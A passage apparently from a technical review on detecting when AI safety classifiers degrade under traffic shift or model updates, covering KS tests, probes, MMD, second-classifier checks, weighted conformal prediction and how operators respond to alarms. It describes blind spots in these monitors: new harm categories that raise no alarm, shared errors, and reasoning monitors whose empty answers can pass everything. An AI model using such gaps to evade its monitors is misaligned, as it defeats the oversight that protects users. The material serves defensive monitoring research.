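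Sandoval and Topcu tested a more gradual version of the change described earlier, with the share of exchanges from a new category of harm rising from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. A probe estimates from the safety classifier's activations, rather than its scores, whether each verdict is wrong, and their monitor counts the suspicious cases. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category's share had reached 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 exchanges had arrived since the change began, roughly 420 of them from the new category.

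A KS test on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes, at a typical share of 13.4%. This simpler test had no false alarms in 90 streams without a change, compared with 14 for the probe-based monitor, though by the rule above its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.3%. In later runs, several categories appeared one after another, and each was added to the reference before the next. Two of these five sequences ended with a category that set off no alarm. Nobody labelled anything without an alarm, so the operator could not have known whether the new category was doing harm.

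### Checking the filter after a model update

An update of the base model is easier to check because the operator knows when it happens. The operator can keep a fixed set of harmless prompts and score them again with the new model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested probes this way on 16 public updates, with thresholds set for 1% false positives. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC barely changed. An update from one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next nearly eliminated false positives, but recall fell from 74% to 37%.

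The study's check fits a normal curve to the harmless scores before and after the update and compares the shares above the old threshold. Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of them exceed the threshold of 2.33. If the update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, about 6% will exceed it. When the researchers applied the check to many layers of the first group of models, it flagged 92% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the rest.

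A KS test on the same scores caught slightly more of the damaged cases but cleared only 54% of the undamaged ones. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often near the middle, whereas a 1% threshold depends on the highest scores. A KS alarm is therefore a reason to measure the error rate at the threshold, but that rate may not have changed.

### Embeddings, second classifiers and labelled samples

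Operators can also watch embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a classifier represents each text. Leong used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the recent texts + average similarity within the reference texts − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If the groups have the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. This test detected the shift in all 120 streams once it had 100 new prompts. It set off false alarms in 0% to 10% of windows without a shift, depending on the classifier. Embeddings can also change while the scores stay the same, so this test might detect harm that the classifier scores as harmless. But a new harmless topic can change the embeddings just as much.

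Disagreement between two classifiers is more closely related to errors, because at least one of them must be wrong. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested a version of this for services whose staff may not read users' text. A second model receives the text and the guard's verdict and estimates whether the verdict is correct. For each of 13 datasets, the second model's examples came only from the other 12.

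With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the second model, estimates of whether Granite Guardian's verdicts were correct were right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for assuming that every verdict was correct. For Qwen3Guard, the gain was 8.5 to 11.2 points, and it was positive on only six to eight of the 13 datasets, depending on the prompting method. There are only two possible verdicts, so judging whether one is correct amounts to classifying the text again. The gain for Granite Guardian therefore mainly shows that GPT-5.4 was the better classifier. If two classifiers make the same error, they will agree and the error will go undetected, as would have happened with the guards that all missed insecure code.

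Some services also forbid automated systems from reading the text. Faulkner and colleagues tested a version that uses only a noisy fingerprint of each text, and its estimates ranged from 0.5 points worse to 3.1 points better than estimates that assumed every verdict was correct.

Only labels can establish how often the filter errs, but simple random sampling is inefficient when harm is rare. If 60 harmful exchanges pass among a million, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 6% chance of including any of them. If 40 of the 60 are among the 10,000 passed exchanges with the highest harm scores, a random sample of 1,000 from that group would include about four, and each would count as ten in the estimated total. Sampling only high-scoring exchanges misses harm that the filter confidently scores as safe, so some low-scoring exchanges should also be labeled, including samples from new languages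 and topics.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal thresholds lose their guarantee when traffic changes, and reweighting the old examples can sometimes restore it. The version Leong tested gives each text a set of possible labels: "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. The system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. Coverage is the share of texts whose set includes the correct label, and the target was 90%.

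The method gives each old, labelled text x_i a weight based on how common such texts are in the new traffic:

w_i = p_new(x_i) / p_old(x_i)

Suppose the old texts were 90% English and 10% Portuguese, and the new traffic is half and half. Each English text gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each Portuguese text gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Among 100 old texts, the ten in Portuguese then count as much as the 90 in English. The method next finds the smallest q for which

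Σ w_i over old texts with α_i ≤ q, divided by (Σ_j w_j + 1), is at least 0.9

Here α_i is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, and the 1 is the weight of the new text. A label enters the set if its α is at most q.

Nobody knows p_new and p_old, so Leong estimated their ratio by training another classifier to tell old texts from new ones by their embeddings. An old text that looks typical of the new traffic gets a high weight. The embeddings had 768 to 4,096 dimensions, but there were only a few hundred texts. With so many dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two small groups, even if they differ only by chance.

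For three of the four classifiers, the old texts were perfectly separated from the new ones, so every old text's estimated weight fell almost to zero and the software raised it to the minimum of 0.1. Because all the weights were equal, reweighting had almost no effect. Llama Guard's coverage on reworded prompts had fallen from 89% to 17.5%, and weighting raised it by only 1.5 points. Only the DeBERTa classifier kept useful weights. Its coverage on the same prompts had fallen from 91% to 39.5%, and weighting raised it to 78.5%.

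Leong then used principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings to the 32 directions in which the texts varied most. On public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both classifiers at 128. Leong did not measure the recovery on other kinds of shift.

These gains may overstate the benefit. The method assumes that the mix of texts changes while the correct label for a given text stays the same, but all the old labelled texts were safe and all the new ones were unsafe. Leong also did not measure how often the system abstained. A system that always returned both labels would have 100% coverage without classifying any text, so higher coverage alone doesn't show that the filter became more useful.

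### When a monitor returns no score

Some operators use a reasoning model as a classifier. Its hidden reasoning counts towards the token limit, so if the limit is too low, the answer is empty. In one of Leong's screening tests, the software scored empty answers as 1.0, the highest risk, so several models seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous. If the software had scored empty answers as safe, it would have passed every prompt given to those models.

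With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. With 500 tokens, each returned at least 99 valid scores and separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones perfectly.

Intermediate token limits are more dangerous, because harmful prompts may need more reasoning. o3 gave valid answers half the time at a limit of 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts, but needed 117 tokens to do so on a set of harmful prompts. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve implies that nearly all the harmless prompts would get a score, while o3 scored only 13% of the harmful ones, so a check on ordinary traffic would miss the problem. The harmful prompts were also longer and contained unusual text, so harmfulness may not be the cause of the difference.

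Operators can prevent this failure by counting an empty answer as an error, retrying with a higher limit, and monitoring the share of empty answers. Tests of the limit should include long and harmful prompts.

### What to do after an alarm

An operator should first check for missing scores and software faults, then label a sample of recent exchanges. The best response depends on whether the scores have shifted together, the filter is failing on one group, or it has stopped working entirely.

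| Response | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Set a new threshold | The scores have moved but still rank cases well | Recall falls or false interventions rise |
| Add training data | The scorer ranks a new kind of text badly | Results get worse for other groups |
| Escalate cases | A stronger classifier or a person can judge the doubtful ones | Cost and delay rise, and confident errors may never be escalated |
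| Stop the service | Scores are missing, or severe harm is passing unchecked | Harmless users lose the service |

Setting a new threshold is the quickest response to shift. After the first group of model updates in the frozen-probe study, recalculating the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false positive rate to within 4% of its target, with no new labels. *SpecGuard* recommends recalibrating on representative traffic rather than training a new detector for each dataset. But recall may fall if the old threshold achieved it only by flagging too many harmless prompts. When *Beyond AUROC* recalibrated the attack detector for Llama-2 on real users' prompts, false positives fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, and average recall fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

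New examples can improve detection of a group that was being missed but worsen detection of others. That detector compares each prompt with a set of reference prompts. Replacing 200 of the reference prompts with examples like family G raised recall on that family from 0.2% to 100% for Llama-3, but lowered average recall on the other families from 78.5% to 72.7%. For Mistral, the same change lowered recall on the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of family G.

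Retraining a small correction layer is often enough to bring the system close to its previous standard. Sandoval and Topcu tried this after 100 simulated alarms and came within five points of that standard in 79 cases, using a median of 600 labels. But recall improved in only 44 of those cases, and the median change was 1.4 points. Using all the available labels raised the number of successful repairs only to 87. In one case where retraining the layer had failed, they fine-tuned the safety classifier itself. Its recall rose by 6.3 points, but it blocked too much harmless text in four of five runs until they retrained the correction layer as well.

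Escalation gives the operator time to collect these labels, but it can overwhelm the reviewers. Faulkner and colleagues had to withhold 48% to 62.5% of the guards' decisions to keep the error rate among automatic decisions at 15%, even with the best ranking of doubtful cases.

Stopping the service makes sense when the monitor returns no scores or when labels show that severe harm is getting through and no other check works. It is a poor response to a KS alarm alone, since harmless traffic can trigger one. The operator can often limit the interruption to the affected language or model version, or send those requests to a less capable model.
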